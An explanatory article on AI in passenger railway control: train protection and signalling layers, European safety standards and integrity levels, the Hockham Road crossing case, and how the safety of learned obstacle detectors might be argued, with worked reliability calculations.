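# AI-controlled passenger railways: how their safety is assessed and how their control software is replaced

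## What controls a driverless train, and how much of it is AI?

On a driverless railway, software starts the trains, drives them and stops them at the platforms, with nobody in the cab. Fully automatic metros date from the 1980s, when the Port Island Line opened in Kobe and the VAL light metro opened in Lille, according to *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, by Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues at EPSF, the French rail safety authority. Paris opened its automated Line 14 in 1998, and Barcelona opened the first part of its Line 9 in 2009. Madrid expects to run trains without staff on its Line 6 in 2027, according to the Spanish technology site Xataka (2026).

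UITP, the international association of public transport, counted 64 fully automated metro lines in 42 cities at the end of 2018, with a total length of 1,026 km (*World Report on Metro Automation*, 2020). A later study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger counted 1,686 km in 2023, about 9% of the world's metro length, according to Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030*. The study expects more than 3,400 km by 2030, based on about 50 projects under way. That forecast is probably too high. UITP had earlier expected the 2018 length to triple by 2023 if confirmed projects kept to plan, but it grew by about two-thirds, or by less if the later count includes more kinds of line.

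None of the early lines needed artificial intelligence in the present sense, because engineers wrote the rules that the trains follow. A learned component's behaviour instead comes from training on data. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Thales, the French railway SNCF and other firms, describes classical software as essentially deterministic and governed by its instructions, and learned software as stochastic and governed by its data. The main question about any "AI train" is therefore where the learned component sits in the control system and how that part of the system can affect the train.

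### From one platform to the next

Take a metro train standing at a platform, with a junction between it and the next station.

The trip begins in the control centre, where automatic train supervision (ATS) runs the timetable. ATS compares each train's position with the plan and requests a route through the junction shortly before departure.

The request goes to the interlocking, which moves and locks the points, the movable rails that steer a train onto one track or another. Before opening the route, it checks that no other train is on the route, that no conflicting route is in force, and that the points have physically reached the right position. If any check fails, the route stays closed, even if ATS repeats the request.

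Automatic train protection (ATP) then uses the open route to set limits on how far the train may go and how fast it may travel at each point. An onboard computer measures the train's speed and position and constantly compares them with these limits. If the train exceeds a limit, ATP cuts the motors and applies the emergency brake, whatever other systems are commanding.

Automatic train operation (ATO) then drives the train. It accelerates, holds a speed, coasts to save energy, and brakes to stop at the right spot along the platform. ATP confirms that the train is stationary and in the right place before it releases the doors on the platform side. ATS may hold the train for a few seconds to even out the gaps between trains, and then it requests the next route.

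The grades of automation (GoA) describe how much of this work people still do.

| Grade | Who drives | What staff on board still do |
|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | A driver, on sight, as with a tram in street traffic | Everything |
| GoA1 | A driver, with ATP enforcing the limits | Drive, watch the track, work the doors |
| GoA2 | ATO, between stations | A driver in the cab watches the track, usually starts the train, and takes over when something fails |
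| GoA3 | ATO | An attendant, not in the cab, helps with doors and emergencies |
| GoA4 | ATO | Nothing; the train can run without staff |

The grade of automation describes how a train is staffed, so a GoA4 metro may contain no learned software and a train driven by a person may contain a good deal of it.

### How CBTC keeps trains apart

Older signalling divides the track into fixed blocks and allows only one train in each at a time. Even if only a train's last axle is still inside a block, the train behind can't enter it. Communications-based train control (CBTC) avoids leaving that track unused. Each train works out its own position, typically from wheel sensors and beacons between the rails, and reports it by radio. A trackside computer works out where the rear of the train ahead is, allowing for error in the reported position, and sends the following train a limit on how far it may travel,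 set just short of that point. The limit moves forward with the train ahead, which is why engineers call this a moving block.

The distance that the following train needs is, in simplified form,

d = v·t + v²/(2b) + m

where v is its speed, t the delay before the brakes take hold, b the rate at which it slows down, and m a margin for position error. Suppose t is 2 seconds, b is 1 metre per second squared and m is 50 metres (round numbers, for illustration). A train at 80 km/h then needs about 340 metres, and a train at 40 km/h only about 135. The separation shrinks as the trains slow down, which fixed blocks cannot match.

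Real designs allow for worse conditions than the formula does. They assume that the train is still under full power when the fault occurs, that the rails are slippery, and that the train ahead could stop instantly.

A current example is Chennai, where the first 15 km of the metro's Phase II opened on 11 October 2026 with a CBTC system that Hitachi Rail designed for GoA4. Mint reported that the system manages acceleration and braking, recalculates suitable speeds in real time and lets trains run as little as 90 seconds apart. On the illustrative numbers above, 130-metre trains could pass a point on plain track about every 21 seconds. Most of the difference comes from station stops, because a train has to brake, stand with its doors open and clear the platform before the next one can come in.

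Engineers can measure or bound every quantity in this calculation in advance, which is a large part of why conventional software handles it well and CBTC needs no learned component.

### Which failures can cause a collision

If the interlocking moves the points under a train, the train can derail. If it opens two conflicting routes, two trains can collide. If ATP sends a limit that lies beyond the rear of the train ahead, the following train will hit that train, because no other system backs up ATP. Railway engineers call these wrong-side failures because they leave the railway less protected. Engineers require the functions involved to be developed to the highest safety integrity level, which has the most rigorous development requirements.

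Faults in ATO and ATS are much less serious because they do not make trains collide. If ATO accelerates a train when it should brake, ATP makes an emergency stop, which delays the service and may bruise some passengers. A wrong decision by ATS sends a train to the wrong branch or lets a queue of trains build up outside a terminus. These faults can be expensive, and on a crowded metro a long stoppage between stations brings dangers of its own.

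The division has limits:

- It holds only while ATP is working. When ATP fails, staff move trains at low speed on spoken or written orders, and a wrong train position on an ATS screen can then mislead the person giving the orders.
- ATP guards only against dangers that appear in its inputs. It has the positions of trains, the state of the route and the speed limits. It has no input for a person on the track or a fallen tree.

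Metros keep people and trees off the track with tunnels, viaducts, fences and platform doors. Ordinary railways rely largely on the driver to spot them.

### The closed track and the open line

An automatic metro depends on equipment on both the train and the track, which exchange data through a purpose-built system. Boucault and colleagues describe an autonomous train as one meant to run on existing tracks without modifying them. Such a train has to read the coloured lights beside the line, which are meant for human drivers, and detect anything lying in front of it. Learned software is hard to avoid here because nobody has a complete list of rules for what a person on a railway looks like in fog, whereas software can learn to recognise people from labelled images.

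A learned component needs a different kind of proof from conventional software. Boucault and colleagues point out that conventional software gives the expected result if its set of rules is complete, correctly coded and correctly executed. Correct code is not enough for a learned component, because the result also depends on parameter values that no designer chose.

They distinguish between learned components that take part in a safety function without a person routinely checking their output and those that inform a person who then decides. Their definition of safety involvement also covers conventional software that has already passed its safety demonstration but now acts on information from a learned component. For example, if a learned camera system reports a red signal as green, even an ATP computer with a flawless record will apply the limit for green and let the train pass the red signal.

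Human oversight does not remove the danger entirely. An operator can question a false alarm, but receives no alarm when a crack detector misses a crack.

One of their examples shows that the consequences of a detection error depend on how the train responds. A detector classifies the view ahead as no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock or smoke. The train brakes for a human, an animal, a tree or a rock, but speeds up to the permitted maximum for smoke. Confusing an animal with a rock therefore has no consequence, while mistaking a rock for smoke sends the train into the rock at full speed. A single accuracy figure for the detector would not show the difference between these errors.

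### Where railways use learned components now

Maintenance is the easiest place to start, since a person usually checks the model's output before it affects the train. In China, high-resolution cameras beside the line photograph passing trains, and AI searches the images for small defects and alerts engineers, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Hiện đại hóa đường sắt nhờ AI*, which draws on China Daily. PCI (2026), a Chinese supplier, advertises similar image analysis for overhead wires and other infrastructure. These claims come from a vendor, but they are plausible.

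The same Vietnamese report describes AI in dispatching that helps to plan timetables and allocate routes on a network with more than 4,000 trains and nearly 10,000 runs a day. It also describes a large AI model for railway dispatching that is in pilot operation. The metro operator RATP Dev recommends "AI-supported supervision" in *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*. This is ATS work, and the interlocking still checks every route, so a bad suggestion should cause short delays but no deaths.

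Some trains also advise their drivers. The CINOVA2.0 regional train, which the Chinese state-owned manufacturer CRRC put into passenger service in January 2024, suggests the most economical use of power to the driver, according to *我国新型城际市域智能列车上线运营*, by 宋 and 邓 in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The train also carries more than 130 fault-prediction models, a term that can mean trained networks or tables of thresholds.

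Of the tasks AI might do on a railway, obstacle detection is the most closely tied to braking. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng reports that Chinese railways use AI to spot obstacles and animals along the line, and that operators respond to the alerts remotely. CRRC (2026) lists both active and passive obstacle detection among the onboard systems of a fully automated train for Hangzhou's Line 12 that left the factory in April. Passive detection generally uses a bar ahead of the front wheels that triggers the brake on contact. Active detection uses sensors that scan the track ahead, and it doesn't have to involve machine learning, since a laser scanner with fixed thresholds can also do it.

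If such a detector uses machine learning and can trigger the brake, its safety authority depends on the line. On a closed track with working ATP, it can stop a train but cannot authorise one to move. A false alarm causes a delay, and a missed obstacle leaves passengers no less safe than they would be without the detector, unless someone has removed a fence or raised train speeds because of it. On an open line without a driver, a missed obstacle can cause a collision, because the detector has replaced the only person watching the track.

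None of these accounts describes a passenger line on which a learned component has that second kind of authority, where a train would hit an obstacle if the component failed to detect it. Boucault and colleagues treat driverless signal reading as an application that has yet to be authorised and still raises open research questions. Such a line could still exist, and manufacturers' descriptions are often too vague to tell.

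### VELLINK and the phrase "AI-run"

VELLINK, a metro train that CRRC's Changchun subsidiary developed with Chengdu Rail Transit Group and others, illustrates the vagueness. CRRC showed it at InnoTrans, the Berlin rail fair, on 22 September 2026. Its makers call it the world's first metro train with embodied AI, meaning AI inside a physical machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them. China News Service's *中国VELLINK数字地铁亮相柏林轨道交通展* (2026) lists "AI driving" among the train's technologies. In People's Daily Online's *中国初のエンボディドAI搭載デジタル地下鉄車両が公開* (2026), design manager Yin Hang describes a shift from passively executing commands to actively optimising operation.

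The sensing is the clearest part. *Китайски компании представят интелигентни и зелени железопътни технологии на InnoTrans 2026* (Novinata.bg, 2026) reports that the train has more than 600 sensors, along with cameras, radar and an on-board computing platform. CRRC engineer Liang Shiguo told Xinhua that the train recognises conditions on the line, monitors its own equipment and warns of faults (车 and 朱, 2026, *综述丨绿色与AI加速融合 中国轨道交通技术亮相柏林*).

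Accounts differ on what the train does with all this. ITHome's *我国首列具身智能数字地铁列车 VELLINK 亮相* reports a claim that VELLINK can set its own driving strategy, using radio links between trains, the on-board computers and a large AI model that CRRC built. Xataka calls the model AIZOR. But in its press release for the fair, CRRC (2026) describes AIZOR as being used in research and development, manufacturing and maintenance, and the sensor network as a way to watch the track, detect faults and cut maintenance costs. The release also describes a driving platform that uses deep learning, but that platform is for a hydrogen freight locomotive. Liang described trains that run, decide and dispatch for themselves as a future development.

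"Driving strategy" could mean that the model chooses where to accelerate and where to coast, within limits that a conventional ATP enforces. This is ATO's job, and mistakes would waste energy and make trains less punctual. The term could also mean that the model decides how closely to follow the train ahead, which is ATP's job and could kill people if done wrong. The radio links between trains don't show which meaning is intended, because conventional software can also use them to calculate a safe separation.

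Xataka noted that CRRC's published material does not make clear how far the AI intervenes in accelerating or braking, or which decisions remain with conventional control and safety systems. VELLINK has electromechanical brakes, in which electric actuators produce the braking force, but this does not show which computer commands them. According to ITHome, the designers halved the number of control computers by merging the systems for intelligent running, passenger services and real-time monitoring. This may matter more than the type of brake, because railways have good reason to isolate ATP from everything else on the train, so that a fault in the passenger displays cannot affect the brakes. An assessor would want to know whether VELLINK's ATP is separate from the merged systems, but ITHome's account leaves this unclear.

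The train is most likely a metro train with many sensors, learned perception and perhaps learned planning, under conventional train protection. CRRC's wording is a poor guide to how much AI its trains use. A year earlier, the company had already credited a regional train with "self-sensing, self-learning, and self-decision-making functions", as Victor (2025) reported in *China's CRRC debuts standard intelligent regional train in Qingdao*.

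It is also unknown how CRRC will validate the intelligent functions before passengers depend on them, as Xataka observed. The head of the rail business at TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company, praised the train at the fair, and 刘 (2026), in *中国轨道交通技术在国际舞台上广受赞誉*, quotes his congratulations and his hopes for working with CRRC. His praise is not an assessment, and neither that report nor Novinata.bg's mentions a certificate.

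## How is conventional train control software shown to be safe?

Before a railway uses conventional control software to run passenger trains, the supplier must explain in writing why the software is safe, and an assessor independent of the supplier must check that argument. For example, the supplier must show that the interlocking prevents two trains from entering a crossover at once, because they could collide. A crossover is a short piece of track, with points at each end, that lets trains pass from one line to the line beside it. Two trains collided at a crossover in Hong Kong in 2019 during trials of new signalling software.

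### The European standards

CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, divides the subject as follows:

- EN 50126 covers the railway system as a whole. Its second part, *EN 50126-2:2017* (2017), contains the methods for assessing risk, deriving safety requirements and setting safety integrity levels (SILs).
- EN 50129, whose latest edition is CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), covers electronic signalling systems, including the evidence that a supplier must present in the safety case.
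- EN 50716, published as CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), covers software for signalling and for trains. It succeeds EN 50128, and European countries have until 30 October 2026 to withdraw national standards that conflict with it.

Systems already in service do not have to meet each new edition of a standard. EN 50716 applies in full to existing software only after a major modification, so a metro can run for decades on software built to older rules. CENELEC notes that after a partial upgrade, a system may no longer comply with any single edition of EN 50129.

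Cybersecurity has its own standards, and its requirements conflict with those for safety. CENELEC acknowledges that a security patch should go out quickly, while a change to safety software should first go through full testing and approval.

### From a hazard to a number

The work starts with a hazard analysis, in which analysts ask, for each function, what would happen if it did nothing, did the wrong thing or acted too late. At the crossover, the hazard is that the interlocking lets a train in while another train is there or has permission to enter. Possible causes include a sensor that reports an occupied section as empty, a mistake in the program, corrupted memory, or a wrong entry in the list of conflicting routes.

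The railway then decides how often it can tolerate this hazard. Suppose, for illustration, that it will tolerate one collision at the crossover in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Most of the time no second train is near, so suppose also that only one wrong permission in ten would end in a collision. The tolerable hazard rate is then

10⁻⁹ ÷ 0.1 = 10⁻⁸ per hour

Under *Railway applications*, an earlier guide to allocating safety integrity requirements, the supplier then divides this rate among the functions that can cause the hazard. If train detection and the interlocking's logic can each cause the hazard alone, their rates add up, so each might get 5 × 10⁻⁹. The supplier then looks up the SIL for that rate.

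| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | One dangerous failure in roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 years |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 years |

The years assume one unit running continuously. They are based on *Collision between a train and tractor at Hockham Road user worked crossing* (2017), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), except for the SIL 2 figure, which follows the pattern of the other rows. EN 50716 adds a fifth level, Basic Integrity, below SIL 1.

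Both functions at the crossover are assigned SIL 4. The steel lock that holds the points in place has no SIL, because under EN 50126 SILs apply only to electronic functions.

When a supplier shows that a function meets its rate in the table, the calculation counts only random failures, such as a component burning out. A programming error is not random in this sense, because it is present in every copy of the software from the first day and causes a failure whenever certain conditions arise. There is no accepted way to calculate how often this will happen, so for software the SIL determines how rigorously the supplier must work.

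Short, a retired signalling engineer, finds this arrangement ambiguous in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* If programming errors cause dangerous failures more often than the table allows, the function has missed its target, whatever the hardware calculation showed. Short says the link between SIL 4 methods and a SIL 4 failure rate began as expert opinion. The link is also rather coarse, since EN 50716 requires the same techniques for SIL 3 as for SIL 4. A supplier who moves software from SIL 3 to SIL 4 claims a tenfold lower failure rate without having to use different techniques.

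### From the number to working software

Engineers now turn the hazard into requirements that someone can test. For the crossover, these begin with the interlocking's usual checks on the track, the points and conflicting routes. The engineers might then add two rules for less ordinary situations:

- The interlocking keeps the points locked and conflicting routes closed until the train has left the crossover, even if a controller cancels the route.
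- It treats a missing or contradictory report from a sensor as a report of a train.

The last requirement turns a broken sensor into a delay. Without it, the same broken sensor could cause a collision.

In a common design, two computers each work out whether a route may open. If their results differ, the signals stay red. This catches a random fault in one computer, but not a programming error if both run the same program, because both will produce the same wrong result.

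Programmers guard against programming errors by following the way of working set out in EN 50716. They divide the software into modules with clearly defined interfaces, record which code meets which requirement so that an outsider can trace one to the other, and log every change. The standard's tables rank the available techniques for each integrity level.

Verification means checking each stage of the work against the one before it, first the design against the requirements and then the code against the design. To check the requirement about missing reports, a verifier would look for the code that handles a sensor that has stopped reporting, and a tester would disconnect a sensor to see what happens.

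Validation tests whether the finished system is fit for its intended use. At the crossover, testers open one route and then request every conflicting route, and the system should refuse each request. Software can pass verification and still fail validation. If the engineers had forgotten the requirement about cancelled routes, for example, the code would meet all its requirements and still let a second train in.

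The data used to configure an interlocking program needs separate checks from the program itself. Suppliers sell the same program to many railways and configure it for each track layout with lists of sections, points and conflicting routes. If the list for a station omits a conflict between two routes at a crossover, even a faultless program will open both routes. EN 50716 therefore has a separate clause on preparing and testing this data.

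### The safety case and its assessor

The supplier gathers the evidence in a safety case. Under EN 50129, the safety case must show that the supplier managed quality and safety properly throughout the project. It also includes a technical safety report, which explains why the design is safe and what happens when parts of it fail.

There are usually several safety cases, each relying on another. One covers the interlocking product wherever a railway uses it, and another covers this station, with its own data and crossover. The product's safety case normally sets conditions, such as how often staff must test the sensors, and the station's case has to show that the railway meets them. CENELEC wants railways in different countries to accept one another's approvals of generic products, which saves repeating years of work, but this does not apply to approvals of specific installations.

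The independent safety assessor then judges whether the software meets its requirements and suits its purpose. Assessors review documents, question the engineers and check samples of the evidence. The law may also require an authority to approve the software separately.

Assessors can miss flaws in a safety justification. On 20 October 2017, four trains ran on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales without temporary speed restrictions, because the signalling computer had not reloaded them after an automatic restart. One train approached a level crossing much too fast for the crossing to give road users enough warning. According to RAIB's *Summary of learning* (2023), the software had a single point of failure that affected both loading and displaying the restrictions. Network Rail, which owns the infrastructure, and an independent assessor had both reviewed the safety justification without finding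 this weakness. The justification had a non-standard format, based on documents from another project that was still in development. That project later made changes that dealt with the problem, but neither reviewer knew about them.

An independent assessor provides good protection against a supplier neglecting safety to meet a deadline. This protection is weaker when the supplier's documents are unclear, because the assessor works from the same documents as everyone else.

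### Why testing cannot settle the question

For a SIL 4 function, an operating record cannot replace this documentation as evidence of safety, because the software would have to run for an impossibly long time.

If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion hours, the test has to be so long that software with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through it without a failure:

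e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

One train would need to run day and night for about 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 trains running 20 hours a day would need about 400 years, with no dangerous failures and no changes to the software. Even at the highest failure rate SIL 4 allows, one in 100 million hours, the fleet would need about 40 years.

The calculation also assumes that conditions during testing resemble those in future service. A fault at the crossover that appears only when a sensor recovers during a restart could go undetected through millions of hours of testing in which that never happens. Testers can create such situations deliberately, but only the ones they think of.

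Short added up the operating hours he could find across the whole industry, which has accumulated more than any one railway. He counted 300 million hours for European train control units on board trains, after cutting the raw figure by two-thirds because trains stand idle and some of the units were only on order. Four makes of interlocking added about 410 million. He knew of no accident caused by a dangerous failure of any of this equipment, but he assumed there had been one and calculated a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour.

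This is encouraging, but less precise than it looks. Treating zero accidents as one gives an upper limit on the accident rate that holds with about 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the limit is about 4 × 10⁻⁹, which is still within the SIL 4 range. The bigger problem is that SILs concern dangerous failures, most of which don't end in an accident. Short had heard first-hand accounts of "two or three" dangerous failures, depending on whether one counts a failure found before the equipment entered service. Suppliers and railways rarely publish such cases. The total also combines different products, so it is decent evidence that the industry's methods generally work but weak evidence that a particular interlocking is safe.

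### What formal proof adds

Unlike testing, which tries one case at a time, a mathematical proof can cover every case at once. The B method, a technique for writing software together with its proof, has long been used on metros. Matra Transport used it for the safety software of Paris's Line 14, and Siemens, which later took over that business, used it for the Canarsie Line in New York.

Engineers using B begin with an invariant, a statement that must always remain true. At the crossover, let *a* be true when route A is open and *b* be true when the conflicting route B is open. The invariant is

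not (*a* and *b*)

The operation that opens route A can run only when *b* is false. To prove it safe, the engineers assume that the invariant holds and that *b* is false before it runs. Afterwards *a* is true and *b* is still false, so the invariant still holds. The engineers do the same for every other operation. If the invariant is true at the start and no operation can break it, it will be true after any sequence of operations. If a programmer forgets the condition on *b*, the proof fails in the dangerous case, where route B is already open.

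The first version is too abstract to run on a computer. Engineers refine it in steps, proving at each step that the more detailed version does nothing the previous one ruled out. A tool then translates the last version into code. These proofs can replace much of the testing of individual modules, and cover combinations of events that no tester would have tried.

However, the invariant above does not prevent every collision. If a controller cancels route A while a train is still on the crossover, *a* becomes false, route B may open, and a second train can run into the first. The proof is still correct, but the engineers proved a property of routes when they needed one about trains. iESM, a body of guidance on engineering safety management, makes the general point that controlling design faults makes a system safe only if the safety requirements are right.

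Adding "no train on the crossover" to the conditions repairs this requirement, but the software can check that condition only through its sensors. A proof of a general-purpose program also does not show that the list of conflicting routes matches the actual track. Engineers can check such lists with formal tools too, if they have an accurate description of the track to compare them with.

Model checking is more automatic. A computer works through the states that a model of the system can reach and looks for a dangerous one. The number of states makes this difficult, since fifty track sections, each either empty or occupied, already have more than 10¹⁵ combinations. Seisenberger, ter Beek and colleagues (2022) explain in *Safe and Secure Future AI-Driven Railway Technologies* that tools often save time by searching selectively, in which case finding no error does not prove that there is none.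 The tools are also complicated enough to contain bugs.

When a model checker finds a violation, it normally produces the sequence of events that leads there, which anyone can try on the real system, but otherwise it produces only a "yes", which gives an assessor nothing to check. Seisenberger and colleagues proposed that the tool also produce a certificate that a much smaller, formally proved program can check. They described this technique as still in its infancy.

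Formal proof is useful for a function like the crossover because it can remove a whole class of programming errors. But it does not refute CENELEC's view that there is "no known way to prove the absence of faults" in reasonably complex safety software, especially faults in its specification and design.

### Hockham Road: when the customer does not understand the argument

A railway that buys a safety system needs to understand why it is safe, even if the supplier is reputable and the system seems to work. Network Rail learned this at Hockham Road, a farm crossing in Norfolk where vehicle drivers open the gates themselves.

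In 2012 Network Rail fitted the crossing with EBI Gate 200, a warning system made by Bombardier. A driver pressed a button and got a green light if no train was near, or a red light if one was within 40 seconds. Two small industrial computers controlled which light was shown. Network Rail required SIL 3, but Bombardier could not find an off-the-shelf computer of this kind with that rating. Bombardier used ordinary ones and argued that the system as a whole reached SIL 3.

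Network Rail approved the product in March 2012 after a trial at another crossing. RAIB found that the approval referred only to test reports, and that nobody noticed the safety case was missing. Some of the engineers apparently felt under pressure to install this kind of equipment quickly and trusted Bombardier's reputation. The engineer in charge retired that June, and his successor assumed he had already checked the SIL. An independent assessment was not issued until January 2014, and it did not refer to any safety case.

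A Network Rail engineer found the gap only when reviewing the old files after Bombardier applied for approval of a software update in December 2014. Bombardier replied that it had written a safety case but had not supplied it. It had also withheld a software verification report, citing intellectual property.

In 2015 Network Rail commissioned an independent review. The reviewer found no evidence that the system failed to meet its safety requirements, but judged that Bombardier's argument could support SIL 1 at best. On the scale above, SIL 1 allows a hundred times as many dangerous failures as SIL 3.

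The argument relied on a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that can lead to a dangerous event, in this case a green light with a train coming. Such a calculation depends heavily on whether the computers fail independently. As an illustration, with figures that are not Bombardier's, suppose that each computer fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, that staff repair every failure within 24 hours, and that a false green needs both to fail. If the failures are independent, the rate is

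2 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × 24 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

Two mediocre computers would make a SIL 4 system if their failures were independent. But if 1% of one computer's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as a shared software error, those failures alone add 10⁻⁷ per hour to the system's failure rate, making it 20 times higher. The reviewer found that Bombardier had not convincingly shown that the faults were independent, or even that a fault in a single computer could not produce a false green. The reviewer also considered Bombardier's reliability figures for the computers too optimistic.

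Network Rail withdrew its approval in October 2015 and switched the system off. Drivers at Hockham Road went back to telephoning the signaller. On 10 April 2016, a signaller lost track of a train's position and let a tractor cross when the train was about a minute away. The train hit the tractor at 84 mph and seriously injured the tractor driver. RAIB concluded that a working EBI Gate would probably have prevented the accident.

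It is unclear whether switching the system off was a mistake. Users had twice reported a green light while a train was passing, but investigators found no fault, and telephoning the signaller has its own dangers. If a signaller made a dangerous mistake in one call out of 10,000, the crossing's usual traffic of 24 vehicles a day would lead to about one such mistake a year. A genuine SIL 1 system should fail dangerously no more than once in ten years, so on these rough numbers the lights were safer than the telephone. But Network Rail could not be sure that the system met even SIL 1, and a driver who sees a green light has little reason to look for a train. RAIB accepted that the company had taken reasonable steps to resolve its concerns before withdrawing the system.

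Network Rail had a better opportunity in 2012, when it could have refused approval until it had a safety case its own engineers understood. It would then have known the system's weaknesses before anyone depended on the lights. Bombardier later redesigned EBI Gate around a commercially available SIL 3 computer, and Network Rail accepted that version for trial in September 2016. The British rail industry has since adopted a standard, RIS-0745-CCS, on what customers must do to assure themselves that safety software is sound. RAIB urges customers to start this work at the earliest stages of procurement.

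## How can a component that learned from data be shown to be safe?

At Hockham Road, the reviewer could follow Bombardier's fault tree and point out its weaknesses. A reviewer has much less to follow in a learned component. Even a small image detector has about three million parameters, set by training, and no engineer can explain what each one is for.

Judging by published error rates, no learned component comes close on its own to meeting the targets for conventional safety software. Researchers have therefore tried to build a safe system around an unreliable component, but each approach depends on an assumption that is hard to prove.

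### Where the conventional argument fails

The conventional safety argument starts from a specification. Engineers can list everything an interlocking must check before it opens a route, but they can't list everything a detector should count as a person on the track. In practice, the training images and their labels serve as the detector's specification, so any case missing from the images is also missing from the specification.

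*Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) explains why the later steps also work less well. A verifier of conventional software can trace a requirement to the code that meets it, but cannot trace "detect a person lying down" to particular parameters in a network. Testers of conventional software also measure how much of the code their tests have run, because untested code may hide unwanted behaviour. A network runs nearly the same code for every image, so a test on a single random image can score well on this measure while revealing almost nothing about the network's behaviour. People also cannot review the parameters by reading them. Tests on separate images only partly make up for these problems.

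Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, concluded from published results that both neural networks and conventional image processing still missed at least 2% of obstacles. In their worked example, a detector misses 4%, and a train meets an obstacle, or conditions that spoil the detector's images, twice a day. A single detector would then fail about once every 12 days. They adopt a target of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, which is one failure in more than 1,000 years.

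A supplier could follow every clause of EN 50716, the current software standard, and still not know whether its detector finds people. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) write in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that the standard's Annex C describes the challenges of AI only in abstract terms. Thomas and Conrad add that the standard offers no guidance on when a supplier may use AI, how to implement it or how to certify it.

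### What the French authority asks for

EPSF's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a discussion paper, sets out conditions under which the authority could accept learned components. EPSF admits in the paper that it has no expertise in machine learning.

The paper describes three causes of error, using the example of a component that recognises a clear signal. The component has to separate all possible images of signals into those that show "clear" and those that don't. The type of model the designers chose may be unable to represent the boundary between the two groups exactly. The training images may leave out situations that occur on the line. Training may also stop at parameter values that are good but not the best available.

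A formal proof of accuracy looks out of reach for now, so Boucault and colleagues assume that the safety argument will be partly statistical. EPSF has four requirements:

- The applicant must determine and demonstrate an accuracy level for each output, within a stated scope of use.
- A monitoring process must confirm that this accuracy lasts.
- After an incident, investigators must be able to reproduce what the component did.
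- Staff must have the skills and tools to question its output.

Investigators can reproduce an incident only if the railway freezes the model before it enters service and records its input data. If the model isn't frozen, it could have changed by the time anyone examines it.

The accuracy requirement is much harder to meet. The European design targets that EPSF cites are 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for a function whose failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident, and 10⁻⁷ for a critical one. EPSF does not say how many tests would be enough. Applying the formula for failure-free operating hours to test images gives a rough estimate. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one obstacle in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 independent cases without a miss. For one in a million, they need about 3 million.

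The cases also have to resemble the line, and continue to do so as it changes. EPSF points out that accuracy can fall when a sensor ages, the windscreen in front of a camera has a different tint, or the railway installs a new type of signal gantry. The four requirements are sensible, but the first mostly restates the problem.

### How good does a detector have to be?

An obvious benchmark is the driver the detector replaces. Thomas and Conrad cite a simple estimate of one human error per 1,000 hours, which would set a fairly strict target for the detector. They also cite research showing that, even in good visibility, drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles. This figure would set a much easier target, though perhaps one that is hard to defend after an accident.

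Experts have proposed targets from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3. The German research project safe.trAIn, which studied driverless regional trains, instead aimed for the detector to fail in no more than 1% of the cases where it is needed.

A failure rate per encounter can be compared with a failure rate per hour only if we know how often trains meet obstacles. A detector that fails 1% of the time meets the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour if a dangerous obstacle appears once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous running. Gleirscher and colleagues assume two encounters a day, which is more than 8,000 times as often. Their figure includes spoiled images and was meant as an example, but a factor of 8,000 is larger than any likely improvement in neural networks. A railway setting a target should start by counting obstacles on its own line.

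### Six detectors instead of one

If two detectors each miss 4% of obstacles and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same obstacle 0.16% of the time. Gleirscher and colleagues base a design for driverless freight trains on this calculation. The design limits the trains to 120 km/h because nobody had published reliable error rates for camera detection at higher speeds.

The design pairs two detection channels in a module, each with its own camera, processor and power supply. One channel uses a neural network, and the other can use conventional image processing. If either reports an obstacle, the module reports an obstacle. The train carries three modules and brakes unless all three report a clear track, so an obstacle goes undetected only if all six channels miss it:

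0.04⁶ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ per encounter

With two encounters a day, the hazard rate is

(2 ÷ 24) × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is about 300 times better than the target. A single module would fail about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, over 1,000 times too often. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵ for this figure, which doesn't follow from its own inputs.)

Everything depends on the misses being unrelated, and fog shows how easily that can fail. Take two channels that each miss 4% of obstacles on average, but do so unevenly. The following figures are invented. In clear weather, which covers 95% of encounters, each channel misses 1%. In fog, which covers the other 5%, each misses 61%. Even if the misses are unrelated within each kind of weather, the share that both channels miss is

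0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.61² ≈ 0.019

That is 1.9%, about 12 times the 0.16% that comes from multiplying the averages. It would exceed safe.trAIn's 1% target, whereas 0.16% is well below it.

Adding channels helps much less than it would if they were independent. With six channels, the share of missed obstacles is about 0.05 × 0.61⁶, or 0.26%, and the hazard rate is about 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, some 2,000 times the target. Going from two channels to six cuts the misses by a factor of seven, instead of nearly 400,000.

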